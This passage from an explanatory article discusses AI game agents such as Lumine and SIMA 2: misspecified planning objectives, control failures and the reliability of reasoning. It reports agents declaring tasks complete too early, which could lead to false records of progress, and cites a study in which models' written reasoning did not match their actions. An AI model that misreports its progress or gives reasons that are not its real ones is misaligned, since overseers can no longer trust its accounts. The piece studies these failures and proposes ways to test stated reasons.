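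Other prompts remained after the researchers removed the description. Whenever an agent ended its turn, a program told it not to stop and to "continue doing whatever you want to do". An agent could rest only by replying with something like a single full stop, as some did. The instructions in the memory file also suggested labelling beliefs as verified facts or hypotheses and noting what would confirm them, which may have encouraged the agents to run experiments. The study therefore shows what these agents choose when a program keeps them going, but not that they would have explored without prompting.

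### A planner with the wrong aim

Most planners in games have an assigned aim, and a better planner may pursue a misspecified aim more effectively. Zeng and colleagues define their agent's objective as completing the task with as few interactions as possible. This suits ARC-AGI-3, where the score depends on completing tasks in few interactions. On the invented map, a planner with this objective would investigate the tower only if what it learned might save steps. Once it knew the tower was only a ruin, it would take the road every time.

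Instructions in ordinary language can contain the same error. A player who tells a companion to "get us to the gate quickly" may mean that there is no time for the tower, or only that the companion should stop fighting every enemy. A language model might guess the right meaning from the conversation, but it would have very little evidence. It could also ask. SIMA 2, for example, can ask its user to clarify an ambiguous request, which would often be better than guessing for a companion character.

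### Subgoals that go wrong on the way down

Low-level control can fail even when the subgoal is sensible. In tests of instruction-following, Lumine's agents sometimes defeated two of the three enemies in a task and then wandered off. When told to pick up the flower on the left, they sometimes turned away and looked for another one. More often they failed to recognise the target, especially if it was small and blended into its surroundings. When an agent couldn't find something, it tended to turn by a large angle, which could move a visible target out of view.

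More detailed instructions can help. One version of the agent collected a floating object in 20% of attempts when told just to collect it. When told to climb the stone pillar on the right and then collect the object on its left, it succeeded every time. Each figure comes from only about five attempts, but the difference is large. A planner may therefore need to account for which instructions its controller can carry out when dividing "visit the tower" into smaller steps.

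Extra subgoals also add risk. Suppose a controller completes each leg 90% of the time and any failure ends the run. The agent then reaches the gate 90% of the time if it goes directly, but only 81% of the time if it goes to the tower first. If the controller can report a failure and retry each leg once, with the same chance of success, these figures rise to 99% and 98%, so the detour adds very little risk as long as there is time to retry.

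Reporting back doesn't help if the planner misreads the situation. The thinking version of Lumine wrote 593 thoughts during the story mission, and 8.8% of them contained errors. Most often, it described something that wasn't there or got the character's condition wrong. The next most common error was concluding too early that a task was complete. An agent that does this could record that it had visited the tower when it had only reached the door.

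### Stated reasons and actual causes

The reasons an agent writes down may not be what caused its choice, so they may not show whether it climbed a tower for the view or to find the gate. Lumine and SIMA 2 both learned from explanations added after the play was recorded. For Lumine, annotators watched recordings of people playing and described the reasoning behind the actions. For SIMA 2, Gemini Pro added reasoning to recordings of successful play.

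Lumine completed more of its mission with the thoughts than without them, so they do affect its behavior, but a thought may not give the real reason for the action that follows it. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found cases where models' written reasoning didn't match their actions. They compared eight language models, all trained to reason in writing, with 32 people on simple grid games with unknown rules. The models took about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time. When they played the same level again, the models took a median of 45 to 88 steps, depending on the model, while people took 32.

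The main cause was that some models repeated their first winning route exactly, even after describing a shorter one in their reasoning. The earlier moves were still in the model's input, and they apparently influenced its choices more than the better plan did. Botos and colleagues found that this was less common in larger Qwen models and almost absent in the DeepSeek models, so it may be a weakness of particular models. Still, it shows that an agent can state a good reason to take one route and then take another.

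An experimenter can test a stated reason by changing it and seeing whether the behavior changes too. The deletions from the island agents' memories tested knowledge about blocks and throwing this way, but not motives. Before the agent walked through the stone forest, it wrote, "I want to feel it now." An experimenter could restart the agent from that moment many times, remove the sentence in half of the runs, and compare how often it took the walk. If it walked equally often with and without the sentence, the sentence probably wasn't the reason.
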